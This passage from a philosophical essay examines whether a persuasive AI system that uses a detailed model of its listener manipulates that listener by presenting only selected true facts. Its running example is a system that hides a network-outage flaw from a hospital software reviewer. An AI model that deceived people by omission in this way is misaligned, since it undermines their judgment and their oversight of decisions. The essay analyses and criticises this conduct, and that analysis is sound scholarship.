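Persuaders can mislead people in this way while knowing very little about them. Angus and Andrejevic report that in the 2024 US presidential election, a political action committee linked to Elon Musk told Arab-American voters that Kamala Harris was a diehard ally of Israel and told Jewish voters that she was an avid supporter of Palestine. The committee used the same method as Peter, though without his careful arguments, and needed only a rough idea of each voter's background. According to a study by Eitan Hersh that van Gils and colleagues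 summarise, US campaigns between 2008 and 2012 relied mostly on public voter records and often lacked accurate information about what voters wanted.

A persuader who understands the listener better has less excuse for leaving facts out. Breakey does not require persuaders to search their memories for every fact that might matter to a listener, so if Anna had no idea that Bob would care about fetal development, her silence about it would not be manipulative. But the better she understands him, the more facts she can recognise as important to him, and the more she has to disclose. A system that could predict a reviewer's reaction to every consideration would never have ignorance as an excuse for an omission.

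Targeting also lets the persuader leave out less. Suppose there are ten considerations in favour of the software and ten against, one of which is that it stops working when the hospital's network fails. A system that knew little about the reviewer might have to hide all ten against to be confident of approval. A system that knew about the reviewer's bad night during an outage could hide only the one about the network and present the other nineteen. The reviewer would probably think the document unusually fair, and someone checking it for balance might agree.

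Yet it is hard to follow Grice's maxim without knowing something about the listener, because how much information an exchange requires depends on who is asking. The one-way street matters to a driver but not to someone on foot, so the passer-by has to notice the car to give a good answer. Likewise, a system with no information about the reviewer might put the network problem on page nine, among a dozen technical details, while one with information about the outage could put it on page one.

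## Can a rational listener correct for arguments picked to persuade?

People usually trust a speaker a little less when they know the speaker wants something. The hospital reviewer, knowing that the system picked its five arguments to get approval, could likewise give those arguments less weight. Reducing their weight by the right amount might cancel the effect of the selection. Probability theory lets the reviewer calculate that amount, but only from facts about the system that the reviewer may not have.

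### What are five favourable facts worth?

A fact's likelihood ratio measures how strongly it counts for or against a claim. It is the probability of finding the fact if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Suppose trials show fewer dosing errors 60 per cent of the time when new software is better than the old, and 30 per cent of the time when it is worse. A trial that shows fewer errors then has a likelihood ratio of 2. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer should multiply their prior odds that the new software is better by 2, so even odds become 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67 per cent.

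Ratios multiply when the facts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the software is better, finding one fact doesn't change the chance of finding another. Five independent facts, each with a ratio of 2, move even odds to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent. But the system has twenty considerations, ten in favour and ten against. If each one in favour has a ratio of 2 and each one against has a ratio of ½, the twenty ratios multiply to 1, and a reviewer who saw them all would stay at even odds.

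The five facts are true, and the reviewer weighs each one correctly. But the reviewer would be wrong to treat them as if they had turned up by chance. The evidence is that a system looking for five favourable facts found five. The likelihood ratio for that event is the chance of finding five if the software is better, divided by the chance if it is worse. If the system could always find five, both chances are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the reviewer should not change their view of the software at all.

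Bad software may sometimes have too few good points to fill a list. Suppose each consideration comes from a separate check, which favours the software two-thirds of the time if it is better and one-third of the time if it is worse. The system presents five favourable results whenever it has them, and the reviewer can't tell why it chose those five. (The numbers are invented.)

| Checks the system ran | Chance of five or more favourable results if the software is better | Chance if it is worse | Likelihood ratio of being shown five | Reviewer's confidence, starting from 50% |
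|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 0.4% | 32 | 97% |
| 10 | 92% | 21% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 85% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.0 | 50% |

The reviewer could read the same five facts in every row. Only the number of checks that produced them differs, and the proposal does not have to include that number.

Even a perfect correction doesn't replace the missing facts. With twenty checks, a reviewer who saw every result, went with the majority and tossed a coin in a tie would choose correctly about 94 per cent of the time. A reviewer who sees only five results and corrects perfectly ends up 54 per cent confident, which is accurate but little help in choosing.

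In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" who is trying to sell you a box that may contain a diamond, and who cannot lie but can leave out facts. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds really are more likely to have one. The preceding essay, *The Bottom Line*, compares the arguer with a curious inquirer, who examines the boxes before writing down a conclusion. The inquirer's conclusion depends on what is in the boxes, whereas the arguer's is "evidence only of which owner paid the higher bid".

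dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that making a convincing case is hard. An arguer with ordinary resources will fail to make one for many false claims, so success is some evidence of truth. In the table, this is right for twenty checks and hardly matters for forty. The reply depends on the arguer's resources being ordinary. A persuader with a good listener model can look for facts that this listener overrates, so it will fail less often when its conclusion is false, and its success will be weaker evidence that the conclusion is true.

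### Can the reviewer learn from what the system leaves out?

The reviewer could also treat silence as evidence. In 1981 two economists independently showed that if buyers are sceptical enough, a seller's best policy is to reveal everything, a result known as unravelling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a box that holds up to 100 apples to show how a buyer can correct for what a seller leaves out. The seller knows how many apples are inside and may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the exact number.

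A reviewer who followed this reasoning would ask what the software does when the hospital's network fails. If the system didn't answer, the reviewer would assume the worst, so the system would gain nothing by withholding the answer.

The argument depends on several conditions, which the hospital may not meet. Buyers have to be able to check what the seller says, and they can check a diamond's weight more easily than a claim that a product will make them happy. Disclosure also has to take little effort. Grossman points out that a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to ulcer research might first have to give the patient four years of medical training. And the buyer must know that the seller has counted the apples, because otherwise silence could mean that the seller doesn't know the number.

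The buyer also has to know what to ask about. Li, Peitz and Zhao model a product with an ingredient that may be harmful. Some consumers know about the ingredient but not how much the product contains, so they can be suspicious when the firm doesn't say. Others have never heard of it and notice nothing missing. A reviewer who didn't know that ordering software can depend on a network would also notice nothing missing.

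Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman with many pieces of information. He acknowledges that the proof relies on a strong assumption, which is in effect that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, which is close to the reviewer's situation. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports as many of the most favourable facts as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one reported. The buyer is therefore not fooled, but still never learns the unreported facts.

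The buyer in Milgrom's model also knows how many facts there are and agrees with the salesman about which are more favourable. But when a system ranks facts by their predicted effect on one reviewer, that reviewer has never seen the ranking.

### A judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can gain a great deal even while hiding nothing from a listener who understands the persuader's whole method. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and thinks convicting the innocent is exactly as bad as acquitting the guilty, so the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to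 run, and must then report the full result.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect one, the judge convicts 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing a deliberately imprecise investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts. In the other 40 cases, the judge knows that the defendant is innocent. The conviction rate is therefore 60 per cent.

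No design of the investigation can get more than 60% of defendants convicted. A rational judge's estimates of guilt, averaged over all the results the investigation might produce, must equal the starting estimate of 0.3. The judge convicts only when the estimate is at least 0.5, so convicting a share *c* of defendants contributes at least 0.5 × *c* to that average. Since 0.5 × *c* can't exceed 0.3, *c* can't exceed 0.6. More generally, if the starting probability *p* is below the judge's threshold *t*, the highest possible conviction rate is *p*/*t*.

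The judge knows all this and is no worse off on average. Without the prosecutor, the judge acquits everyone and is right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the prosecutor, the judge is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, also 70 in total, but the 30 errors are now innocent people sent to prison instead of guilty people set free. The prosecutor's investigation has gained convictions without making the judge more accurate, although a perfect investigation would have made all 100 verdicts correct.

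Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor could not gain more by communicating with a rational judge in any other way, such as choosing which facts to report after the investigation. Like the judge, a perfectly rational reviewer who knew the system's method would do at least as well on average, by the reviewer's own standards, as by ignoring the system. But the system could still decide most of the outcomes.

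### What does knowing the judge add?

When choosing the investigation in this example, the prosecutor knows no more than the judge about whether the defendant is guilty. But the prosecutor does know the judge's threshold for convicting, which is a simple model of the listener. To see how much this knowledge helps, we can extend Kamenica and Gentzkow's example with invented thresholds. Suppose half of all judges are lenient and convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, while the other half are strict and convict only when it is at least 0.9.

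| What the prosecutor does | Lenient judges convict | Strict judges convict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows each threshold and designs for it | 60% | 33% | 47% |
| Doesn't know, and designs for strict judges | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Doesn't know, and designs for lenient judges | 60% | 0% | 30% |

The formula gives 60 per cent as 0.3/0.5 and 33 per cent as 0.3/0.9. At any estimate of guilt, the share of judges who would convict is at most that estimate divided by 0.9. The estimates must average 0.3, so a prosecutor who doesn't know the thresholds can't win more than 33 per cent on average, whatever the design.

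Lenient judges make more mistakes when the prosecutor knows they are lenient. When the prosecutor doesn't know which judges are lenient, they get the investigation meant for strict judges, which wrongly points to guilt for only about 3 innocent defendants in every 100 cases, so they are right about 97 per cent of the time. When the prosecutor does know, they are right 70 per cent of the time and convict about 27 more people per 100, all of them innocent. The judges are equally rational in both cases, and the prosecutor is equally honest and wants the same thing, so the only difference is what the prosecutor knows about the judges.

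A persuader's understanding of the listener can therefore leave even a flawless reasoner worse off, but it doesn't always. If more than about 56 per cent of judges were lenient, a prosecutor who knew only that proportion would design the investigation for lenient judges anyway, so identifying them would make them no worse off. Knowing the judges' thresholds would also do no harm if the prosecutor wanted correct verdicts, because he or she would run the most informative investigation for everyone.

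A prosecutor who is wrong about the judge can do very badly. Robertson studies judges who give more weight to a wrongful conviction than to a just verdict, and finds that a prosecutor can benefit even when they feel this very strongly, but only by not underestimating it. Knowing what the judge already believes also helps. Suppose the prosecutor designs an investigation for a judge who puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, but the judge actually puts it at 0.25. A result that points to guilt would raise the judge's estimate to only about 0.44, which is too low to convict, so the prosecutor would never win. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) changes Kamenica and Gentzkow's example so that the judge still knows the prior probability of guilt but the prosecutor, who is inexperienced, doesn't.

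A listener who wants to limit a persuader's advantage has a reason to keep some things private. A reviewer who tells the system "I'd approve this at 70 per cent" reveals the minimum it has to prove.

### Can a persuader's personal data help the listener?

In the prosecutor's case, better knowledge of the listener could help only the prosecutor. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) presents a model in which it often helps the listener too. A buyer has time to learn about only one of a product's two features. A seller without personal data picks which one to show at random, while a seller with data shows the one this buyer will value more, as when a ski resort advertises family activities to parents and parties to younger people.

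Suppose a product has two features, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the seller shows only the better one, which is worth 0.8. A buyer who doesn't suspect that the seller chose which feature to show expects the other to be worth 0.5 and values the product at 1.3. A buyer who realises that the seller showed the better feature knows the other must be worth less than 0.8, so expects 0.4 and values the product at 1.2.

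Wary buyers usually gain from the seller's data, because seeing the better feature also tells them something about the worse one. If the buyer's alternative is worth 1, the average outcome in this example works out to 1.125 when the seller has no data and about 1.148 when the seller has data and the buyer is wary. If the buyer is unwary, the seller's data raises the chance of a sale from 50 to 75 per cent, but the average stays at 1.125 because the gains from extra good purchases offset the losses from extra bad ones. With other distributions of value, unwary buyers can gain or lose.

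Competition can protect unwary buyers. If several similar sellers all select information in this way and prices are fixed, an unwary buyer overrates every product but still picks the same one as a wary buyer would. If prices are personalised, an unwary buyer who faces a single seller pays more than the product is worth to them and would do better to stay out of the market. With personalised prices and two sellers, even wary buyers lose, because selective information makes the products seem more different and lets the chosen seller charge more. Wary buyers gain again once there are enough sellers.

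Hoffmann and colleagues also apply the model to elections, and find that voters can benefit when both candidates target them. This result is more favorable to campaigns like that of Peter, Mitchell's honest politician, than the moral argument about his omissions is. But buyers and voters in the model know that there are two features and that they have seen only one, whereas Peter's voters may not know that he has a transport policy.

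More importantly, the buyer in the model correctly judges how much the feature they are shown is worth to them. A parent who reads about family activities learns about something they want. But the hospital reviewer may be overrating the outage record, so they can't safely conclude that the hidden facts are weaker. Those facts might include stronger reasons for the software, such as the reduction in dosing errors, as well as reasons against it.

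### How suspicious are people in practice?

Experiments suggest that people correct for a speaker's motives, but not enough. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had one player learn a secret number and choose whether to reveal it to another player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher. Unravelling predicts that players will reveal every number except perhaps the lowest. Players with low numbers often kept quiet, however, and the guessers then guessed too high.

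Telling listeners about a speaker's motive may not enable them to correct for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. When the experimenters disclosed this, people discounted the advice somewhat, but the advisers also exaggerated more, and the discount was too small to make up for it. The experiment shows that a speaker who expects a discount can plan for it, but it doesn't directly show how people would treat true facts picked to persuade, because these advisers could say whatever they liked.

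Studies of conversations with AI give only indirect evidence about suspicion. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, which argued against their initial view. About half barely changed their opinion, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted partway back. Messages that relied more on authority tended to persuade less, both in a group of 32 people and in an earlier set of 750 debates. People may be wary of such appeals, but the researchers didn't vary what participants knew about the AI's motives, so there could be other explanations.

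A persuader can also try to lower the listener's guard. People filter what they hear by how reliable and well-meaning the speaker seems, which psychologists call "epistemic vigilance". Freeborn and colleagues suggest this could be one reason empathy is associated with success in the Reddit debates they studied. Empathy may make the speaker seem less like an opponent, so the listener discounts what follows less. If so, a persuader who knows what a particular listener takes as a sign of good faith can choose true statements that reduce this discounting, as well as ones that support the conclusion.

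Too much suspicion also does harm. *Markets for Rhetorical Services* describes how American makers of patent medicines such as Dr. Shoop's Restorative once increased their sales with pamphlets full of lies. Customers gradually learned that any firm could make fantastic claims, whatever it was selling, and became so sceptical that the advertising market nearly collapsed. Even an honest firm with a good product would have found it hard to advertise.

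In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends selectively refusing to be persuaded by arguments. He describes finding eccentric theories of ancient history convincing, then the rebuttals equally convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. If false arguments in a field sound as good to you as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true (its likelihood ratio is 1), so Alexander recommends sticking to what you believed before.

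This is the right response to the bottom row of the table. But Alexander could fall back on what most historians believe, whereas a reviewer who ignored the system would still have to decide at even odds, and would be as likely to reject good software as bad.

### What would the reviewer need to know?

To correct for the selection without ignoring the facts altogether, the reviewer needs to know the system's goal, roughly how many facts it had to choose from, and how it chose them. How it chose can matter a great deal. Suppose the reviewer knows that the system ranked its twenty checks by how much a favourable result would impress this reviewer, then worked down the list and presented the first five favourable results.

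How strongly the five facts support the software depends on how many unfavourable results the system skipped to find them. If the facts came from the first five checks on the list, it skipped none, and they favour the software by the full 32 to 1. If the fifth fact came from the tenth check, the system skipped five unfavourable results, which cancel the five it presented. If the fifth came from the fourteenth check, the system skipped nine, and the reviewer should move to 16 to 1 against the software.

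A reviewer can sometimes work out part of the ranking. Suppose a reviewer once worked through a bad outage and knows that the system has this information. If a proposal praises the supplier's record on outages but doesn't mention network failures, the reviewer should be alarmed, because the system is unlikely to have omitted the subject by accident. A reviewer who doesn't realise that the system has this information can infer little from the same omission. A hidden listener model is therefore harder to correct for than one the reviewer can inspect.

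With a human lobbyist, the reviewer can make a reasonable guess at all of this. Lobbyists have limited time to look for facts and judge people in familiar ways, so the reviewer can imagine being in their place. The guess gets worse as the gap in knowledge grows. A system that knows far more about the software can search thousands of facts, and the reviewer won't know how many there were or what kinds are missing. A system that knows far more about the reviewer ranks those facts by reactions the reviewer may not be able to predict. It can also plan for the reviewer's correction. If it predicts that the reviewer will discount everything it presents by half, it can look for five true facts that will still be persuasive enough after the discount.

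## Is a listener whose response was predicted still using judgment?

A system that can predict how far the hospital reviewer will discount its arguments can probably predict the verdict too. The reviewer may think hard about the proposal, but it can seem that the thinking makes no difference. The worry runs as follows:

1. The system knew what the reviewer would conclude from each set of arguments it could present.
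2. It presented a set that would lead the reviewer to approve the new drug-ordering software.
3. So the reviewer's judgment was only a step in the system's plan.
4. Someone whose judgment is only a step in another's plan is not really judging.

A listener's response can be a predicted step in the persuader's plan and still be an exercise of judgment. Suppose an engineer who has built a sound bridge submits it for inspection, confident that it will pass. The inspector's verdict is a step in the engineer's plan, but the inspector is still using judgment, because the inspector would have rejected a cracked bridge. To decide whether a listener is using judgment, we need to know how the listener would have responded if the reasons had been different.

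### Why prediction leaves judgment in place

Suppose a friend shows you Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Your friend chose it because they knew you would accept it. This prediction is reliable because you can follow a proof. If the proof had contained an obvious mistake, your friend would have predicted you would find it.

Other predictions don't depend on anyone's judgment. Some urinals have a picture of a fly in them to reduce splashing, and the designers could predict that it would work. McKenna points out that the fly gives nobody a reason to think splashing is bad. Both the friend and the designers foresee what someone will do, so the difference between the two cases can't be foresight.

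One might object that you have no real alternative if your friend is certain how you will respond. Philosophers have discussed a similar objection in the debate about free will, where compatibilists hold that people can be free even if earlier events determine everything they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), Susan Wolf thinks that people who cannot help acting on good reasons lose nothing, since the ability to act irrationally would not make them any freer. But she thinks it is unreasonable to blame people for acting badly if they could not have acted on good reasons. Wolf was writing about moral responsibility, but the same asymmetry is plausible for belief. You lose nothing by being unable to resist a sound proof, but a reviewer who could not help approving bad software because of how someone presented the case has lost something important.

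### What it takes to respond to reasons

An example by Harry Frankfurt shows that a person can act on their own judgment even when someone else has guaranteed the outcome. Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and has secretly arranged to take control of Jones if he wavers. Jones shoots Smith without wavering, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he seems fully responsible for it. Gorin adds that Black doesn't manipulate him.

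Similarly, the system might have had a forged safety report ready in case the reviewer hesitated over the five arguments. If the reviewer didn't hesitate, the forgery didn't affect the reviewer's reasoning, even though it made approval certain.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility fits such cases. They look at the process that actually produced the action, ignoring anyone who was ready to intervene but didn't, and ask whether that process would have responded to different reasons. It must recognise reasons in a regular, intelligible way, including some moral ones, and be capable of leading the person to act on a good reason to do otherwise. The process must also be the person's own. They call this "guidance control". It doesn't require the power to do otherwise, which Fischer calls "regulative control".

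Their theory is about actions, but we can apply it to the reviewer's verdict. If one of the five facts had been that the software sometimes mixes up patients, the reviewer would have noticed and rejected the proposal. The reviewer also weighed the facts by their own standards. So the reviewer was using judgment, and the argument at the start of this section fails as it stands.

But the reviewer could respond only to the facts on the page. The reviewer would have approved the software even if the hidden facts had been far worse, for example if it lost every order when the network failed. The reviewer's thinking responds to reasons, but the whole process from the facts about the software to the verdict may not.

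### How arguments differ from implanted attitudes

Philosophers in the free will debate test theories like this one with stories about manipulation. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, retells Alfred Mele's case of the brainwashed professor, but makes the victim a student, Beth. Her professor brainwashes her only after failing to convince her to study all the time. Beth then weighs the reasons for and against a camping trip and decides to stay home and study.

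Beth deliberates both before and after the brainwashing, so the fact that someone deliberated doesn't show that nobody tampered with them. The brainwashing changed the values she deliberates with. While the professor was only arguing, Beth could reject the arguments based on her own values, and she did.

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, by De Marco and Cyr, describes a more violent case from Mele. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people and deliberately made himself that way. Sally wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that the desire fits her values, and kills the neighbour. Many people think Chuck is responsible for his killings but Sally isn't responsible for hers, even though the two now reason alike.

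Some philosophers explain this by saying that Sally's new values bypassed her capacity to assess and endorse them. On that explanation, the hospital reviewer is much better off than Sally, because the reviewer's distrust of forecasts and fear of outages came from years of work, and the system used them without changing them. Other philosophers explain it by the manipulator's involvement. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, say the idea behind these views is that being subject to another agent's will affects our freedom and responsibility. The reviewer, like Sally, was subject to another agent's will.

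One way to choose between these explanations is to consider a case without a manipulator. Natalie starts out as kind as Sally was, but an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values in the same way. If Natalie is no more responsible than Sally, the manipulator can't be what excuses Sally.

Suppose someone had written the reviewer a fair list of all twenty considerations, but a printer fault left only the five that the system would have chosen. The reviewer reads the same page and gives the same verdict. The decision is just as badly informed, but nobody has steered it. The complaint about steering is therefore separate from the complaint about missing information, and it applies only if somebody's aim shaped the selection.

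Derk Pereboom's Professor Plum is a harder case for Fischer and Ravizza. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason more selfishly just before he considers killing White, and they know that he will then decide to do it. Plum is often selfish anyway, so the decision is in character. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom has the neuroscientists calculate that fifteen units of selfishness are just enough. Plum would have spared White if a good journal had accepted one of his papers that day, because he would then have needed sixteen. Plum therefore seems to pass the test of responding to reasons, but Pereboom thinks he isn't responsible.

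The button makes self-interest weigh more with Plum without giving him anything to think about. An argument gives the reviewer a claim to check, reject, discuss with a colleague or come back to a year later. This is the main difference between choosing true arguments and implanting attitudes. But some arguments do a little of both. A vivid enough account of a night without drug orders could make outages weigh more in everything the reviewer reads that day.

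In the free will case closest to the hospital, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the state of the universe to create a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up and makes decisions like anyone else. Many people think he isn't responsible for the act Diana planned, although she only predicted what he would do and chose a starting point, without tampering with an existing person.

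Like Diana, the system predicted and chose, but it chose only what an existing person would read, whereas Diana chose what sort of person Ernie would be. The argument from such cases does not clearly depend on perfect prediction, though some of its critics claim it does. De Marco and Cyr describe versions in which the victim had a small chance of falling unconscious instead, and the victim still seems not to be responsible. If that is right, the system could not be defended on the ground that its prediction of the reviewer's response was only 95 per cent certain.

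### Prediction and control

Eddy Nahmias has suggested that people excuse Plum because they assume the neuroscientists would have increased the dose if he had been a kinder man. Pereboom replies by imagining equipment that can't deliver more than fifteen units, and still thinks Plum is not responsible. Whoever is right about Plum, Nahmias's suggestion helps to distinguish prediction from control. A persuader who knows what the listener will conclude has control only if they would change the arguments as needed to get the same conclusion.

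Predicting a verdict and controlling it can each occur without the other. A colleague who knows the reviewer well may be sure that the reviewer will approve a proposal, but have had no part in it. A salesperson who knows nothing about the reviewer may try one argument after another until something works, and so has more control over the verdict than the colleague despite being worse at predicting it.

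With a good model of the listener, the system can do in one attempt what might take the salesperson twenty. Someone who has rejected nineteen of the salesperson's arguments knows that the twentieth comes from a person who won't take no for an answer. The reviewer doesn't get that useful warning, because the system's failed attempts happen only in its predictions.

Your friend with the proof has very little control of this kind. If you had found a mistake, an honest friend would have given up the claim. Even a dishonest friend could not have used a sound proof to convince you there is a largest prime.

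### Could the system have won the opposite verdict?

Suppose a second system has the same twenty considerations and the same listener model, but wants the hospital to keep its old software. It presents five true arguments against the proposal, and the reviewer rejects the proposal. The reviewer responds to real reasons and reasons equally well in both cases, but the verdict depends on which system wrote the document rather than on which software is better.

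This version of the worry is much stronger because it applies even if the reviewer is judging. The complaint is that the reviewer's judgment no longer serves its purpose, like that of an inspector who can tell good steel from bad but sees only the parts of the bridge that the engineer picks out.

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper on persuasive AI, McKenna calls it a truism that there are usually good arguments for incompatible conclusions. A language model will argue that eating meat is wrong or that it is fine, depending on what someone asks for. McKenna compares such models to the sophists of ancient Greece, as "arguers for hire". But a persuader can have an argument for each side without being able to convince the same person of both. McKenna thinks people are too wary for this to be easy, and only experiments can show how close AI systems come to doing it.

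A persuader's ability to convince a listener of either conclusion explains the listener's sense of being steered better than prediction does. If a friend shows you a proof and correctly predicts that you will accept it, you don't feel steered, because the friend could not have convinced you of the opposite. A buyer who gives in to a persistent salesperson has good reason to feel steered if the same persistence would have sold them a rival product, even though the salesperson predicted nothing.

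A persuader with this ability may still use it well. Suppose a doctor could talk a patient into or out of an operation using only true statements, and always argues for the better option. The patient's decision depends on the doctor's aim, but that aim depends on the medical facts, so the patient gets the right treatment. The patient is still exposed, because an equally skilled doctor who argued for the worse option would have succeeded just as easily. When a persuader can win either way, listeners are no longer protected by their own judgment, and whether they are harmed depends on the persuader's aim.

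This explanation doesn't fit every case of manipulation. In Gorin's example, a cousin argues a religious man out of his faith in order to inherit. The cousin's motive would make this seem manipulative even if no argument could have strengthened the man's faith. People may also dislike being so transparent to someone they can't read, but that objection is about inequality, and they could raise it even if their judgment were working perfectly.

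### Isn't every one-sided education like this?

Schools in two countries can teach different true facts about the same war, and their pupils may reach opposite conclusions about who was to blame. A child from a religious family might have become an atheist if raised by the family next door. If people aren't using judgment when different true reasons would have led them to the opposite view, it seems hardly anyone has ever used judgment.

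Pereboom's argument about Plum relies on a similar comparison. He tells four versions of the story. In the first, neuroscientists intervene directly, and in the second, they program Plum from the start. In the third, Plum grows up in a society that teaches selfishness. In the last, nobody manipulates him, but earlier events still determine what he does. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between each version and the next, and concludes that if Plum isn't responsible in the first, he isn't responsible in the last. The free will philosopher Michael McKenna (not the McKenna who writes about persuasion) reverses the argument. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in the last version, and so should keep an open mind about the first as well.

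Both arguments move in small steps, which Socrates thought was the best way to mislead people. Small differences can add up, and steering is a matter of degree. One way to measure steering is to compare how much the listener's verdict depends on the persuader's aim with how much it depends on the facts.

Suppose that the system gets the verdict it wants 90 per cent of the time if the reviewer hears only from the system, whichever software is better. If the reviewer also hears the other side, the reviewer chooses the better software 80 per cent of the time, whatever the system wants. (The numbers are invented.)

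| How often the reviewer hears the other side | Chance of approval if the system wants it (new software better / worse) | Chance of approval if the system opposes it (new software better / worse) | Difference made by the system's aim | Difference made by the software's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% / 90% | 10% / 10% | 80 points | 0 points |
| Half the time | 85% / 55% | 45% / 15% | 40 points | 30 points |
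| Always | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 0 points | 60 points |

Most pupils are below the top row because they meet other teachers, relatives and books, and have decades to change their minds. A school also gives the same lesson to a whole class, so it can't easily switch arguments whenever one pupil resists. A reviewer who has to decide this week, with one document to go on, is in the top row.

Some kinds of education belong there too. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, the planners of a small community condition people's behaviour from childhood. As Murray and Lombrozo (2017) note, Robert Kane uses this community in an argument about free will where others use evil neuroscientists. Kane calls this kind of influence "covert non-constraining control", because people do what they want but somebody else has arranged what they want. So the appeal to rival sources is a defence of ordinary schooling,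 but not of an education that keeps those sources out.

Rival sources help only if they are independent. McKenna writes that a "marketplace of arguments" should ideally offer a representative sample of the arguments on each side, but worries that the few companies able to build persuasive AI could flood it with arguments for their own views. A reviewer who checked the proposal with three other AI systems might gain little if one company had built them all. The table also holds only if the system cannot weaken the other side's case in advance. If it could identify the colleague the reviewer was going to consult, it could answer that colleague's objections on page two.

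### Can a rational change of mind still violate autonomy?

Nobody can work out most questions alone, although people often describe intellectual autonomy as thinking for oneself. McKenna argues that rationality depends on how well people respond to evidence, not on where they got it. By that standard, changing one's mind because of an AI system's arguments can be rational. McKenna suggests that the benefit of working through a question oneself is understanding.

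John Stuart Mill set a higher standard in *On Liberty*. He thought that people who don't know the other side's reasons, or can't answer them, have no grounds for preferring their own opinion and should suspend judgment. McKenna suspects that this is too much to expect of individuals, but agrees that something has gone badly wrong in a society where nobody can meet the standard. The same could apply to a hospital, where the reviewer need not know every objection to the software if a colleague knows them and will raise them before the decision.

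Trusting someone else's selection can also be reasonable. McKenna discusses Neil Levy's example of an employer who automatically enrols new staff in a pension scheme. Levy treats this as an implicit recommendation, which staff can rationally follow if they have reason to think the employer isn't taking advantage of them. The recommendation is useful because such an employer would not have enrolled them in a bad scheme. If the employer earned a commission and would have enrolled them whether or not the scheme was good, their enrolment would be no evidence of its quality. Likewise, the system's selection of the five arguments is no evidence of the new software's quality if the system would have backed it anyway.

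George Tsai describes a different threat to autonomy, which can arise even when the persuader couldn't have convinced the listener of the opposite view. In an example that McKenna retells, a father wants his daughter to go to law school instead of studying philosophy, and bombards her with arguments for it. His arguments may be good, and she may be rational to accept them, but Tsai thinks that the way he gives them puts pressure on her beyond the reasons themselves. By arguing at the wrong time, he keeps her from engaging with those reasons directly, so her decision reflects less of her own thinking.

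According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer argues in his later work that people who excuse the victims of manipulation are really noticing that the victims lack autonomy, which responsibility doesn't require. If Fischer is right, the reviewer could be responsible for the approval and still have a complaint about how the system obtained it.

Before opening the proposal, the reviewer could write down what a hospital needs to know about any drug-ordering software and how much each point matters. The reviewer would then judge the system's arguments against questions the system did not choose. If one of those questions were what happens when the network fails, the reviewer would notice that none of the five arguments covers it.

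## Is it disrespectful to persuade someone you understand far better than they understand you?

A listener could hear all the important facts, judge every argument well, and still object that the persuader understood them far better than they understood the persuader. Several philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it treats the listener as less than an equal. If inequality makes manipulation wrong, even a persuader who tells the whole truth for the listener's own good might be doing something wrong.

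### A character in someone else's plot

Sarah Buss defended a view of this kind in a 2005 paper on manipulation and seduction. She doubted the common philosophical claim that manipulation is wrong because it damages the victim's autonomy. She argued that manipulated people usually still weigh their options and make up their own minds, and that everyone makes decisions under influences they know nothing about. She also thought manipulation could be harmless. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, recalls her examples from courtship, including feigned indifference and carefully chosen poetry. Buss saw nothing wrong with these if the two people treat each other as equals.

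In a passage that Mitchell and Douglas quote, Buss says a manipulator treats the other person as "a character in his plot", rather than as someone who shares the world with him and whose own plot can affect his in ways he hasn't planned. The complaint is about the lack of reciprocity, since the victim may still be an autonomous character.

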